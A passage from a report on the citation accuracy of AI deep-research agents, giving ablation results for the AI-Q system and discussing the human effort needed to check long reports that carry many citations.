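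Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the notes. In the other, they prompted it not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
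| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering report quality. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement in precision with extracts is clearer, and it fits the finding that errors multiply when agents combine and rewrite their sources.

#### The work left to the reader

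A longer report also takes longer to check. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations. At one minute per citation, checking one report would take more than three hours. Few people check even short answers. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

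*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that as reports become easy to write, checking them becomes the bottleneck. It proposes linking every key claim to the specific evidence for it, because a log of an agent's searches shows which pages it opened but not which one supports a given sentence. A link to the exact lines would make each claim quicker to check.
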